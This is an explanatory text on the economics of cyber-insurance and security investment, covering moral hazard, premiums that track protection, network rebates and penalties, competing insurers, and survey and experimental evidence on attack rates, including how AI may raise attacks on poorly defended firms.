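Cyber-insurance pays part of the cost of successful attacks in return for a premium. A policy does not change how well a firm's protection works, but it reduces the damage the firm has to pay for, which makes protection worth less to the firm. Whether the firm invests less, the same or more depends on what the insurer can observe and how it sets the premium.

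### When the insurer cannot see investment

Suppose an insurer covers 80% of every loss and the firm bears the other 20%, its retained share k. The insurer cannot observe what the firm spends on security, so it charges a fixed premium for the year. The firm's expected cost is

C(a) = k·r·L·p(a) + a + premium

The premium is the same whatever the firm invests, so it does not affect the best investment. The rest of the firm's cost is the original cost function with k·r in place of r. An insured firm therefore invests as much as an uninsured firm that faces only k·r attacks.

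For the example firm on the exponential curve, a retained share of 20% raises the investment threshold from 0.2 to 1 attack a year. The next table shows what the firm does at ten attacks a year.

| Retained share k | Best investment | Infection probability | Expected infections | Insurer's expected payout | Investment plus all losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (no insurance) | $39,100 | 2% | 0.2 | $0 | $49,100 |
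| 50% | $32,200 | 4% | 0.4 | $10,000 | $52,200 |
| 20% | $23,000 | 10% | 1 | $40,000 | $73,000 |
| 10% | $16,100 | 20% | 2 | $90,000 | $116,100 |
| 2% | $0 | 100% | 10 | $490,000 | $500,000 |
| 0% (full cover) | $0 | 100% | 10 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care to prevent a loss when someone else pays for it. The firm's own share of the expected losses is $10,000 in every row except the last, because the firm cuts its protection until the risk it still bears is as large as before. The insurer pays for the whole increase in expected losses.

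An insurer that foresees this has to charge at least $40,000 for 80% cover. The firm's total cost is then $73,000, so insurance is worth buying only if the firm values the reduction in risk at almost $24,000 a year or more. With 50% cover, the firm's total cost is about $3,100 higher than without insurance, which is one reason for insurers to leave a substantial share of the loss with the customer.

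Retaining a share k of the loss multiplies infections by (1/k)^ε, where ε is the size of the elasticity of the infection probability with respect to attacks. When k is 20%, infections rise fivefold on the exponential curve, where ε is 1, and 2.2-fold on the curve 1/(1 + 0.1a), where ε is 0.5. But investment falls by more on the second curve, from $60,700 to $21,600.

Li and Liao (2025), in *To insure or not to insure*, derive the same drop in investment from Gordon and Loeb's model. Their insured firm bears a deductible and any losses the policy excludes. They assume the premium reflects the security the firm had when it bought the policy, so security spending during the policy can affect only later premiums. They also note that the retained loss can include the expected rise in future premiums. If each infection raised the example firm's later premiums by $15,000 in today's money, its retained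 loss would rise from $10,000 to $25,000. At ten attacks a year, it would then spend $32,200 on security instead of $23,000.

Replacing r with k·r works only if the firm's own losses are additive. A deductible that the firm pays at most once a year makes its losses saturate, even if every infection causes new damage. Since saturating losses justify investment on the exponential curve only if L·ξ exceeds e, the example firm would not invest with a yearly deductible below about $27,200, no matter how many attacks it faced. At ten attacks a year, it would spend $23,000 on protection if it had to pay $10,000 for each infection, but nothing if it had to pay $10,000 at most once a year.

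### Premiums that follow investment

An insurer that can observe investment can charge each firm its own expected payout, (1 − k)·r·L·p(a). Economists call such a premium actuarially fair. The firm's expected cost becomes

k·r·L·p(a) + (1 − k)·r·L·p(a) + a = r·L·p(a) + a

The retained share drops out, so a risk-neutral firm invests as much as it would without insurance. At ten attacks a year, the example firm invests $39,100 even with full cover. It pays a $10,000 premium in place of an equal expected loss, and each extra dollar of protection lowers the premium by as much as it would have lowered that loss.

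A premium equal to the average payout across all customers does not have this effect, because no single firm can lower it by investing. An insurer may notice some improvements and miss others. If a share s of the insurer's savings comes back to the firm as a lower premium, the firm behaves as if its retained share were k + s·(1 − k). With 80% cover (k = 0.2) and half of the savings returned (s = 0.5), the effective share is 60%, and the example firm spends $34,000.

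The Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, describes a feedback loop in which better security earns a firm better insurance terms, which make its insurance more valuable. In the formula above, that loop is strong only if s is close to 1.

Insurers also have to cover their own costs, so they charge more than the expected payout. If the example firm bought full cover at 30% above the expected payout, it would act as if it faced 13 attacks instead of ten and spend $41,700 on security, more than without insurance. But a risk-neutral firm would have no reason to buy this policy, because its total cost would rise from $49,100 to $51,700. It would be indifferent to insurance at a fair premium and would decline it at any mark-up.

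### Why insurance can encourage protection

Insurance sells because many buyers are risk-averse. Bolot and Lelarge (2008), in *Cyber Insurance as an Incentive for Internet Security*, write the most that such an agent would pay for full cover as

p·L + π(p)

The first term is the expected loss. The second is the risk premium, the extra amount the agent would pay to avoid uncertainty. An insurer can sell a policy at any price between the expected loss and the sum of the two terms.

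The risk premium is small when a loss is either very unlikely or almost certain, because there is little uncertainty in either case. Suppose an agent has the utility function used earlier, −exp(−w/100) with wealth w in thousands of dollars, and may lose $50,000 once. Its risk premium is about $290 when the probability of a loss is 2%, peaks at about $3,100 when the probability is 46%, and falls to zero at 100%.

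Now suppose that a security product lowers the probability of a loss from p⁺ to p⁻. With full cover at a fair premium that follows investment, the agent bears no risk, so the product is worth the reduction in the premium, (p⁺ − p⁻)·L. Without insurance, it is worth

(p⁺ − p⁻)·L + π(p⁺) − π(p⁻)

Insurance therefore makes protection more attractive if the risk premium would be higher after buying the product than before.

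| Effect of the product on the probability of a loss | Most the agent would pay without insurance | Most it would pay with insurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 90% to 50% | $17,900 | $20,000 |
| From 20% to 2% | $10,900 | $9,000 |

The uninsured agent dislikes the first product because it turns a near-certain loss into an even chance of loss, so the agent might pay for protection and still lose $50,000. Insurance removes that worry, so at a price of $19,000 only an insured agent would buy the product. The second product reduces uncertainty as well as expected losses. The reduced uncertainty gives an uninsured agent an additional reason to buy it, which insurance removes.

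Insurance and protection can thus be complements, each making the other more attractive, as Ehrlich and Becker proved in 1972. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) summarises their finding that market insurance tends to replace self-insurance, such as backups, but can either replace or accompany self-protection. Bolot and Lelarge add that insurance can sometimes coexist with an incentive to protect if the probability of a loss is not very small. In the example, insurance can increase the demand for protection only if the initial probability is above 46%. Below that, any improvement also lowers the risk premium. A well-run firm that rarely suffers a breach would therefore probably value protection less once insured, even if its insurer noticed every improvement.

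### Rebates, penalties and tipping points

An agent that protects itself also benefits others in its network, but under a fair premium it receives no reward for that benefit. Bolot and Lelarge propose that insurers give protected customers a rebate and charge unprotected ones a penalty. They start with Kunreuther and Heal's case of two connected agents.

Suppose each agent is risk-averse, as in the last example, and loses $50,000 if infected. An unprotected agent has a 40% chance of a direct infection, which it passes on to the other agent half the time. Protection costs $20,000 and stops direct infections, but not those from the other agent. The insurer sees whether a customer has protection, but sets each premium as if the other agent had none. A fair premium is then $10,000 for a protected agent and $26,000 for an unprotected one. If the insurer gives protected agents a $3,000 rebate and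 charges unprotected agents a $3,000 penalty, the premiums become $7,000 and $29,000.

The following table shows an agent's total cost for each choice. Where the agent remains exposed to a loss, the cost includes its risk premium.

| Choice | If the other agent is unprotected | If the other agent is protected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither protection nor insurance | $29,100 | $23,100 |
| Protection only | $32,200 | $20,000 |
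| Insurance only | $29,000 | $29,000 |
| Protection and insurance | $27,000 | $27,000 |

Without insurance, each agent protects itself only if the other does, so both can remain unprotected. If insurance with the rebate and penalty is available, an agent whose neighbour is unprotected does best to buy both protection and insurance. Its neighbour then does best to buy protection, and once both are protected, neither needs insurance any more.

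Without the rebate and penalty, insurance can instead discourage protection. If the law required both agents to buy full cover, at a premium of $10,000 with protection or $26,000 without it, protection would save each agent $16,000 in premiums but cost $20,000. Neither would buy protection, even if both would have done so without insurance. Bolot and Lelarge acknowledge that a fair premium can have this effect, even when it depends on whether the customer has protection.

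Bolot and Lelarge say that with compulsory insurance, the rebate and penalty should add up to p²·q·L, where p is the chance of a direct infection and q the chance of passing it on. This total is meant to make agents protect themselves whenever they would have done so without insurance if their neighbour were protected. But the formula leaves out the risk premium π(p), which matters when protection costs more than the expected loss it prevents. In the example, the rebate and penalty would have to total about $7,100 instead of $4,000 to cover those cases too.

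In a larger network, too few agents may have low protection costs to reach the critical mass described earlier. Bolot and Lelarge show that insurance can then persuade a few more agents to protect themselves, after which many others follow without further incentive. They suggest that insurers could have a similar effect by starting with the best-connected agents, but leave the details to future research.

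### Why other models reach the opposite conclusion

Shetty, Schwartz and colleagues (2010) study competing insurers in *Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security*. In their model, a user's risk depends on its own security and that of the whole network. If insurers cannot observe a user's security, there is no insurance market for most parameter values. Where one exists, policies cover only a small part of the damage, and the network is less secure than it would be without insurance.

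Moral hazard explains this result, but Shetty and colleagues also consider insurers that observe security perfectly and at no cost. These insurers cover all damage and contractually require a specified level of security. Users are better off than without insurance, but for most parameter values the network is still less secure. Observing security is therefore not enough to reproduce Bolot and Lelarge's result.

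The rest of the disagreement comes from market structure. Bolot and Lelarge assume a single insurer, which can charge unprotected customers more than they cost. In the two-agent example, a competitor could offer an unprotected agent cover for $26,500. That is $500 more than the expected payout under the insurer's cautious assumptions, and $500 less than the agent would pay for protection and insurance together. The agent would switch to the competitor and remain unprotected, so competition removes the penalty that made insurance an incentive to invest in protection.

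An insurer with few customers also has little reason to reward them for keeping others safe. In the earlier four-neighbour network, a firm's last dollar of security saves the firm a dollar and other firms about 46 cents. An insurer that fully covered only this firm would save a dollar in payouts, while one that fully covered the whole network would save about $1.46 and could pass all of it on through a lower premium. This reasoning fits a study by Annette Hofmann, cited by Bolot and Lelarge, in which a compulsory insurance monopoly that charges according to protection can lead to more security than a competitive market.

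When insurers cannot observe how much firms invest in security, insurance also harms firms that don't buy it. If every firm in the four-neighbour network buys 80% cover at a fixed premium, each spends $12,200 on security instead of $22,300. Attacks then rise from 1.86 to 3.4 a year, and infections from 0.2 to 1. A single firm that stayed uninsured would have to spend about $6,000 more than before, because its neighbours would pass on more infections.

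### One price for everyone

Boonen, Feng and Tong (2025), in *Cybersecurity Investments and Cyber Insurance Purchases in a Non-cooperative Game*, let firms in a network choose both how much to invest in security and what share of their losses to insure. The premium is proportional to the share insured and does not depend on the firm's security. They make this assumption because insurers cannot constantly monitor their customers, and because a model in which insurers adjust their prices would need a separate study.

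They prove that a firm with more cover invests less in security, and that a firm that invests more buys less cover. They call investment and insurance "strategic complements", but the usual term, which Ehrlich and Becker also used, is substitutes. The finding does not contradict Ehrlich and Becker, because their complementarity result requires a premium that falls as investment rises.

In one of their numerical examples, an attacker picks one of five connected firms at random. If the attack succeeds, the infection reaches the other four firms, each of which resists it with a probability that depends on its investment in security. A firm that becomes infected loses its entire revenue of 1. The first three columns give their results, and the expected loss follows from their formulas.

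| Premium for full cover | Share of loss insured | Chance of resisting an infection | Expected loss per firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 82% | 5% | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 24% | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 30% | 0.53 |

In every row where firms buy insurance, the insurer loses money. In the first row, it charges 0.3 to cover a loss of 1 that is certain to occur. This happens because firms in the example count a dollar of premium in full but value a dollar of compensation at between 37 cents and a dollar, so they buy cover only if it costs less than the expected payout. It is credible that insurance reduces investment, but the table cannot show how large the reduction would be in a solvent insurance market.

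A uniform insurance price also changes which firms protect themselves. In La's networks, better-connected agents invest at least as much as less-connected ones. But in Boonen and colleagues' example, when full cover costs 0.3, isolated firms resist an infection 5.3% of the time, firms with one connection 1.4% of the time, and firms with four connections never. The best-connected firms face the highest risk but pay the same price, so insurance is a better bargain for them and they rely on it most.

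### Noisy audits

Cohen, He and Liu (2026), in *A Principal-Agent Mean-Field Game Model of Insurance with Risk Interdependence*, study an insurer that assesses each agent's security effort, with random error, before selling a policy. It gives a discount in proportion to the assessed effort. The policy covers only part of the loss. Agents are risk-averse, may decline the policy, and benefit from the average effort of everyone else.

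The discount makes up for some of the effort that insurance would otherwise discourage. To keep an agent's effort at its uninsured level, their formulas imply that the discount per unit of effort has to be

(1 − k)·|M′| + ½·ρ·(1 − k²)·|V′|

M and V are the mean and variance of the agent's loss, M′ and V′ measure how quickly they fall with effort, and ρ is the agent's risk aversion. The first term is what the insurer saves in expected payouts to this agent. The second makes up for the agent's weaker incentive to reduce uncertainty once it is insured. If effort makes losses less variable, the insurer would have to give the agent more in discounts than it saves on that agent's payouts. It might still gain if the extra effort also protected its other customers.

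In their simulations with 5,000 agents, effort under the contract that maximises the insurer's profit is well below the level without insurance, whatever the agents' average risk aversion. Effort rises with risk aversion when agents are uninsured, but hardly varies with it under the contract. Less accurate assessments lower both effort and the insurer's profit. Random assessment errors also make the discount uncertain, so fewer agents buy the policy.

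The comparison depends on the insurer's aim. Cohen and colleagues choose the contract that earns the insurer the most, while Bolot and Lelarge look for a contract that makes agents protect themselves. Better audits let a profit-seeking insurer encourage security, but it will do so only as far as this raises its profit.

### Insurance when attackers respond

Insurance can also make a firm give up on deterring attackers. In the earlier deterrence example, an uninsured firm does best to deter attackers if it would otherwise face more than 7.4 attacks a year. With 80% cover and a fixed premium, the threshold rises to 37. At ten potential attacks a year, the uninsured firm deters all of them, while the insured firm spends $23,000 and expects one infection.

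Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams (2017), in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, find a similar effect across a group of firms whose combined investment influences how many attackers are active. Insurance lowers total investment and increases the number of attackers, whether or not the premium is actuarially fair. The additional attackers mean that one firm's insurance also harms firms that did not buy any.

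Li and Liao go further and let the attacker decide how likely it is to attack, knowing that a higher threat may lead the firm to buy insurance. An insured firm is easier to breach because it invests less. They propose that the attacker therefore raises the threat just enough to make the firm insure, and no further, since more attacks would lead the firm to improve its security. At this threshold, the probability of an attack is

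t* = premium / (p·(L − L₁))

where L₁ is the loss the firm retains, and p is the infection probability after it has insured and chosen its best investment.

But their risk-neutral firm would not buy insurance at t*. The formula sets the premium equal to the expected payout to an insured firm, which protects itself less than it would without insurance. The firm's total cost would be lower if it stayed uninsured. If the example firm could buy a policy with a $10,000 deductible for $12,000, t* would be 30%. At that probability of attack, the firm's total cost would be $15,000 with insurance and $14,100 without it. The firm would buy the policy only if the probability of an attack exceeded about 34.5%, and the insurer would then expect to lose money on it.

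The attacker may not want to stop at the threshold either. If protection is log-convex, more attacks never lead to fewer infections, so the attacker loses by going past the threshold only if the extra attacks cost more than they bring in. In the example, the insured firm invests nothing until it expects one attack a year, so an attacker with low costs would attack with certainty. Li and Liao are right that attackers can profit when a firm buys insurance, but the exact attack level they propose depends on assumptions that this example does not meet.

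Insurance can also increase what attackers earn. Li and Liao cite research that links insurance cover for ransom payments to more attacks, because the cover provides the money and speeds up payment. In the deterrence example, if insurance doubled what attackers earn from a successful attack, the firm would have to lower its infection probability to 0.5% instead of 1%, which would raise the cost of deterrence from $46,100 to $53,000.

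## What the evidence shows about attack rates and investment

A firm needs figures for its attack rate r, infection probability p(a) and loss L to apply any of these models. Surveys approximate all three, but the results depend heavily on what respondents count as an attack.

### What counts as an attack

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveys businesses every year about the attacks they have noticed. The latest edition, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), covers 2,112 businesses that responded between August and December 2025.

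| Event in the past 12 months | Share of businesses |
| --- | --- |
| Any breach or attack, including failed attempts | 43% |
| Phishing (fraudulent emails or websites) | 38% |
| Any cyber crime | 19% |
| A breach or attack with a negative outcome, such as stolen money or lost files | About 8% |
| A cyber crime other than phishing | 3% |

A phishing email counts as an attack even if nobody opens it, and as a crime if someone responds to it or the attacker targeted that particular business. Even the 19% therefore includes failed attempts.

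The attack rate varies even more than these shares. DSIT estimates that UK businesses suffered 5.19 million cyber crimes in a year, of which about 70,000 did not involve phishing. That is 3.6 crimes per business per year, or about one every twenty years if phishing is excluded. One large company told the interviewers that it blocks more than 1,000 phishing attempts a week, or over 50,000 a year.

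Suppose that company also suffers one infection a year. If it counts every blocked email, r is about 52,000 and p is 0.002%. If it counts only crimes and has 19, the average that victims report, r is 19 and p is about 5%. If it counts only successful intrusions, r is 1 and p is 100%. On the exponential curve and Gordon and Loeb's first family, all three counts give the same best investment, because r and the initial vulnerability v matter only through their product. But r and v must come from the same count. If the example firm on the exponential curve combined an attack rate of 52,000 with a vulnerability based on 19 crimes, it would overestimate its risk 2,700-fold and spend about $79,000 too much.

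Gordon and Loeb's second family, v^(αa + 1), fails this test. A firm that faces one attack with a vulnerability of 50% has the same initial risk as one that faces ten with a vulnerability of 5%, but under this formula spending is more than four times as effective in the second case. This implies that a firm could improve its protection by counting more failed attempts as attacks.

Surveys also miss attacks that nobody notices. Among businesses with fewer than ten employees, 42% report a breach or attack, compared with 69% of large businesses, and DSIT suggests that weaker monitoring may explain part of the gap. Gandal, Riordan and Bublil assembled more suitable data on just under 1,000 small and medium-sized UK firms, with separate figures for attempted email attacks, vulnerabilities, precautions and successful breaches. *Cyber Risk Structure*, a study by the security vendor Trend Micro,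 also separates attack pressure from exposure and damage. It found that risk varies substantially within the same industry, so an industry average is a poor substitute for a firm's own attack rate.

The loss L is no easier to measure. The median business puts the cost of its most disruptive attack at £0, while the most expensive 5% of cases cost £4,000 or more. The models need the average loss, and a firm that used the median instead would never invest. But DSIT has stopped publishing average costs of cyber crime, because a few very large losses make the average unreliable.

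### Why spending and breaches can rise together

To estimate p(a), researchers would ideally compare firms that face the same attacks but spend different amounts. But firms that face more attacks also tend to spend more. On the protection curve 1/(1 + 0.1a), a firm that expects ten attacks a year spends $60,700 and suffers 1.4 infections, while one that expects a hundred spends $213,600 and suffers 4.5. Protection prevents more than 95 infections at the second firm, but a researcher who knew only the spending and the infections might conclude that the extra $153,000 of protection had caused three more.

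On the exponential curve, both firms would suffer 0.2 infections a year, so protection would seem to make no difference. When protection is log-convex, infections at optimally protected firms never fall as attacks increase, so comparing such firms when they differ only in their attack rates cannot show the benefit of spending.

Timing causes a similar problem. If firms buy protection after a breach, a survey that measures both at once will find more protection among the victims. In *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme warn that simple statistical relationships between security and harm give spurious results for such reasons.

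Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to remove both effects. They used an official survey that asked Israeli businesses about twenty security controls, such as encryption and two-factor authentication, and whether they had handled an attack in the past year. The sample was 993 firms that knew of the government's security guidance, and 46% of them had handled an attack.

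The researchers needed an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a firm's precautions but has no other connection with attacks. They used whether the firm said it had fully implemented the guidance, which the government had published in June 2017, at least a year and a half before the attacks in the survey. Other things being equal, firms that said they had done so used 1.24 more controls and were about 5.8 percentage points less likely to report an incident. Dividing 5.8 by 1.24 gives a reduction of 4.7 points per control.

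| Estimated change in the chance of an incident | Each additional control | All six basic controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple regression | +2.3 points | +9.5 points |
| With the instrumental variable | −4.7 points | −37.9 points |

The firms most at risk are large ones with high revenues that sell online and use cloud services. The six basic controls lower their estimated chance of at least one incident in a year from 80% to 42%. If incidents occur independently at random, the expected number per year falls from about 1.6 to 0.5, a reduction of about two thirds.

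The sign reverses, as the models predict, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the six basic controls runs from a reduction of 81 percentage points to an increase of 5. Gandal and colleagues argue that they probably underestimate the benefit, because some firms may have adopted the guidance only after an attack. But they interpret full implementation as a sign of vigilance, and vigilant firms may be careful in ways that the twenty questions do not cover. The method would attribute the effect of that care to the controls and overestimate their benefit.

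Their measure of incidents also includes failed attempts that a security team had to deal with, so it doesn't measure infections alone. They also assume that every control has the same effect, so their estimates cannot show whether returns diminish or whether protection is log-convex.

Gandal and colleagues also describe two studies of American hospitals. Angst and colleagues found more breaches at hospitals that invested more in security. Kwon and Johnson took timing into account and found that hospitals that had invested before a breach were less likely to suffer another.

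### Comparing only firms that met a virus

Another way to reduce the problem is to leave out firms that attackers never reached. Iidaka, Hanamura and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Information Security Measures*, did this with a Japanese survey of 1,767 organisations. They dropped 523 that had not encountered a computer virus during the year and compared 831 that had encountered one but stayed uninfected to 299 that had been infected. Excluding incomplete answers left 742 firms, 26% of which had been infected.

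Two of the nine measures examined made a statistically significant difference. Filtering web content and restricting which storage devices and computers staff could carry in or out each lowered the chance of infection by about ten percentage points on average. In the raw figures, 27.6% of firms that installed security updates were infected, compared with 21.3% of those that did not. Firm size may explain part of this, because large firms installed updates more often and were also infected with viruses more often.

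This comes closer to measuring p(a) than most surveys do, but it still treats a firm that encountered one virus the same as a firm that encountered a thousand. Iidaka and colleagues probably also overstate the benefit of the measures, because they counted only those an infected firm adopted before its infection, but all those an uninfected firm adopted by the end of the year.

### Whether investment follows vulnerability or attacks

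The models predict both how firms choose their spending and what that spending achieves. *Vulnerability and information security investment* (Tanaka, Matsuura and Sudoh, 2005) tested the predictions about spending choices with data on Japanese local governments and found that investment decisions depend on vulnerability. This supports Gordon and Loeb's general approach but provides little evidence of how investment responds to the attack rate, since more attacks and higher vulnerability can move the best investment in opposite directions.

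The evidence from Japanese companies is weaker. Liu, Tanaka and Matsuura (2008), in *Empirical-Analysis Methodology for Information-Security Investment and Its Application to Reliable Survey*, used virus threats to measure vulnerability and found only weak support for the investment model. But they found significantly fewer virus incidents at companies that had maintained technical defences, a security policy and staff training in both 2002 and 2003. This fits the view that protection is a stock firms have to maintain.

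*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how organisations respond to attacks. It matched each of 102 American organisations that had publicly disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with an organisation of similar size in the same industry that had not. A commercial database listed the security products each organisation used in 2018 and 2022.

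| Average coverage | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security functions, out of 5 | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| Core product categories, out of 4 | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| All product categories, out of 12 | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 |
| Number of products | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 |

The two groups had almost the same coverage before the attacks. Afterwards, the victims gained about half a security function and 0.9 product categories more than the others. They also gained about 1.5 more products, but this difference is not statistically significant.

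Firms therefore buy protection after an attack, as critics of simple regressions suspected. But this is not quite the response I(r) in the models. A firm that knows its attack rate has no reason to spend more after an infection, because its budget already allows for infections. The victims may have learned that attacks were more frequent, more expensive or harder to stop than they had thought. They may also have needed to replace damaged systems, or have overreacted out of fear. The database lists products, not spending, so it cannot show whether the victims invested too little before the attack or too much afterwards.

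### How people misjudge infection probabilities

The cost function assumes that managers judge probabilities accurately. In many experiments, people who read stated probabilities treat small ones as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Hughes and Chen (2022), in *Security Investment Over Networks with Bounded Rational Agents*, apply a standard formula for this, named after the economist Drazen Prelec, to security investment:

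w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

Here w(p) is how likely an infection with probability p seems to be. Perception is accurate when γ is 1 and more distorted at lower values. With γ = 0.6, a risk of 1% feels like 8%, and a risk of 90% feels like 77%. Only a probability of 1/e, about 37%, feels as large as it is.

The following table applies this distortion to the example firm, leaving out its budget limit. The firm knows its attack rate but misjudges the chance that an attack will succeed.

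| Attacks per year | Best investment | Investment with distorted perception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | $0 | $350 |
| 1 | $16,100 | $11,000 |
| 10 | $39,100 | $53,400 |
| 100 | $62,100 | $130,700 |

At one attack a year, the firm spends too little because reductions in medium-sized probabilities feel smaller than they are. At a hundred attacks a year, it keeps spending even after making infection very unlikely, because the tiny remaining risk still feels large. Investment therefore rises faster with the attack rate than it would if the firm perceived probabilities accurately. Distorted perception also removes the investment threshold here, because making infection slightly less than certain feels more valuable than it is. A firm whose initial vulnerability is below 100% would still have a threshold.

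Hughes and Chen study how to divide a fixed budget among targets of different value. They prove that as perception becomes more distorted, the budget goes to fewer targets, the ones with the highest value. Their result is theoretical, and people in experiments often do the opposite.

### Laboratory experiments

In *Network defense and behavioral biases* (Woods, Abdallah and colleagues, 2021), paid participants tried to protect a critical part of a computer network. A simulated attacker saw their defences and then took the route most likely to succeed. One network had two routes of three connections each, with one connection in common. Participants had 24 units of defence, and placing x units on a connection stopped the attacker there with probability 1 − exp(−x/18.2).

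The best strategy is to invest everything in the shared connection, where each unit protects both routes. The next table compares this strategy with two mistakes, using the experiment's formula.

| Allocation | Units on the shared connection | Chance of stopping the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best strategy | 24 | 73% |
| Best according to distorted perception (γ = 0.6) | 19 | 69% |
| Equal amounts on all five connections | 4.8 | 55% |

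Woods and colleagues also used separate tasks to measure how each participant perceived probabilities. Participants with more distorted perception allocated their units differently, even in networks where distortion should have had no effect, so the measure may partly reflect how well people understood the task. The researchers also found strong evidence that some participants spread their units evenly and that others preferred to stop the attacker particularly early or late along the route. After accounting for these habits, they still found some evidence that distorted perception affected how participants allocated their units.

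In the example above, spreading defences evenly does much more damage than distorted perception. In *Morshed*, Abdallah, Woods and colleagues (2020) likewise report that human subjects allocate security resources worse than a rational decision-maker would. The network experiment used a fixed budget, so it tests how people divide protection, not how much they buy when attacks increase.

An insurance experiment by Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009), *Insurance decisions for low-probability losses*, comes closer to that question. It found that people bought more insurance against less likely losses than against more likely ones, contrary to earlier experiments. We would expect this if small probabilities feel larger than they are. But the result may not apply to a manager who has never seen a breach, because people who learn about risks from experience instead of stated probabilities tend to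 give rare events too little weight.

Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2007), in *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had subjects repeatedly decide whether to invest in security when their risk depended on someone else's choice as well as their own. The researchers analysed how these decisions depended on earlier rounds, a dependence the static models leave out.

*Coping with Digital Extortion*, an experiment on ransomware, adds an attacker who sets the ransom. It reports that the attacker asks for less when more defenders invest or refuse to pay. A lower ransom reduces the loss from an attack (L), which gives the remaining defenders less reason to protect themselves. Campaigns to encourage investment therefore have only a limited effect on the share of defenders who invest. Most of the theory has considered changes in r, but here the attacker responds by lowering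 L.

### What AI has changed so far

AI could make attacks more frequent, make each successful attack more expensive, or make protection less effective. These changes affect r, L and p(a) respectively, and they call for different responses. The British survey has a rough indicator for each.

| Indicator for UK businesses | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack rate: any breach or attack | 43% | 43% |
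| Loss: victims that lost revenue or share value | 2% | 5% |
| Loss: victims back to normal within a day | 92% | 87% |
| Protection: victims with any negative outcome | 16% | 19% |

The first row does not show attacks becoming more common. The figure had fallen from 50% in 2023/24, mainly because fewer small firms reported phishing, according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025). When the new figures came out, Britain's cyber security minister still urged business leaders to act, saying that AI was making the threat more acute (Reuters, 2026).

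Both could be right, because a firm that already faces fifty attacks a year counts once in the 43% and would still count once if attacks doubled. The survey's question about frequency has the same weakness, since its top category is "weekly or more". Several interviewees thought phishing had increased because it had become easier, but DSIT could not tell whether attacks had risen or companies had become better at detecting them. The survey also ended in December 2025, so it cannot show the effect of AI systems released since then.

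The loss figures suggest that attacks have become somewhat more harmful, but nothing in the survey links this to AI. The share of businesses hit by ransomware, one of the more expensive kinds of attack, fell from 3% to 1%.

DSIT treats the rate of negative outcomes as broadly stable, although it rose from 16% to 19%. Even a clear rise would not prove that protection had become less effective, because a victim that faces more attacks is more likely to suffer at least one bad outcome. In the information and communication sector, the share of businesses that suffered a cyber crime fell from 43% to 22%, while the share that faced attacks stayed about the same. This is consistent with better protection, but the latest figure comes from only 81 businesses.

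Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. According to the article, the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, while the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

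The number of recorded flaws in products does not measure r, which counts attempts against a particular firm. Attackers may use one flaw millions of times and another never, and many attacks, such as a phishing email that asks for a password, need no software flaw. Defenders also find and report flaws so that vendors can repair them, which lowers the infection probability once firms install the update. If attackers exploit a constant share of recorded flaws, twice as many recorded flaws means about twice as many exploited ones, but the effect on a firm depends on whether it uses the affected software, how often attackers try the flaw and how quickly the firm installs updates.

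### Firms that attackers used to ignore

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that AI will do the most harm to "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software and spend little on security. Many of these have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and concentrate on more profitable targets. If AI can do much of the attackers' work, targets that used to be unprofitable become worth attacking.

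AI may also give firms less time to react. Murphy and Stone cite research in which specialists needed about three weeks on average to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, so many would be exposed if attacks took less time to develop.

In the basic model, these are firms below their investment threshold. If the example firm expects one attack every ten years, it should spend nothing. If AI raises the rate to one a year, it should spend $16,100, which would bring its total cost to $26,100. If it still spends nothing, it can expect to lose $50,000 a year.

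If attacks on a well-protected firm increase tenfold and it does not respond to the increase, its infections also increase tenfold. The claim that trailing-edge organizations are the *most* exposed therefore also requires that attacks increase more for them than for firms that attackers already target, and that they respond more slowly. Murphy and Stone make a plausible economic case that attacks will increase more for trailing-edge organizations, but do not estimate how much attack rates will rise.

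For the second, they note that companies tend to increase their security spending sharply only after a successful attack, which fits the behaviour of the ransomware victims that Hajizada and colleagues studied. The British figures are mixed. Among businesses with fewer than ten employees, the share that requires two-factor authentication rose from 35% to 43% in a year. But only 19% of all businesses had trained their staff in cyber security in the past year, unchanged from the year before.
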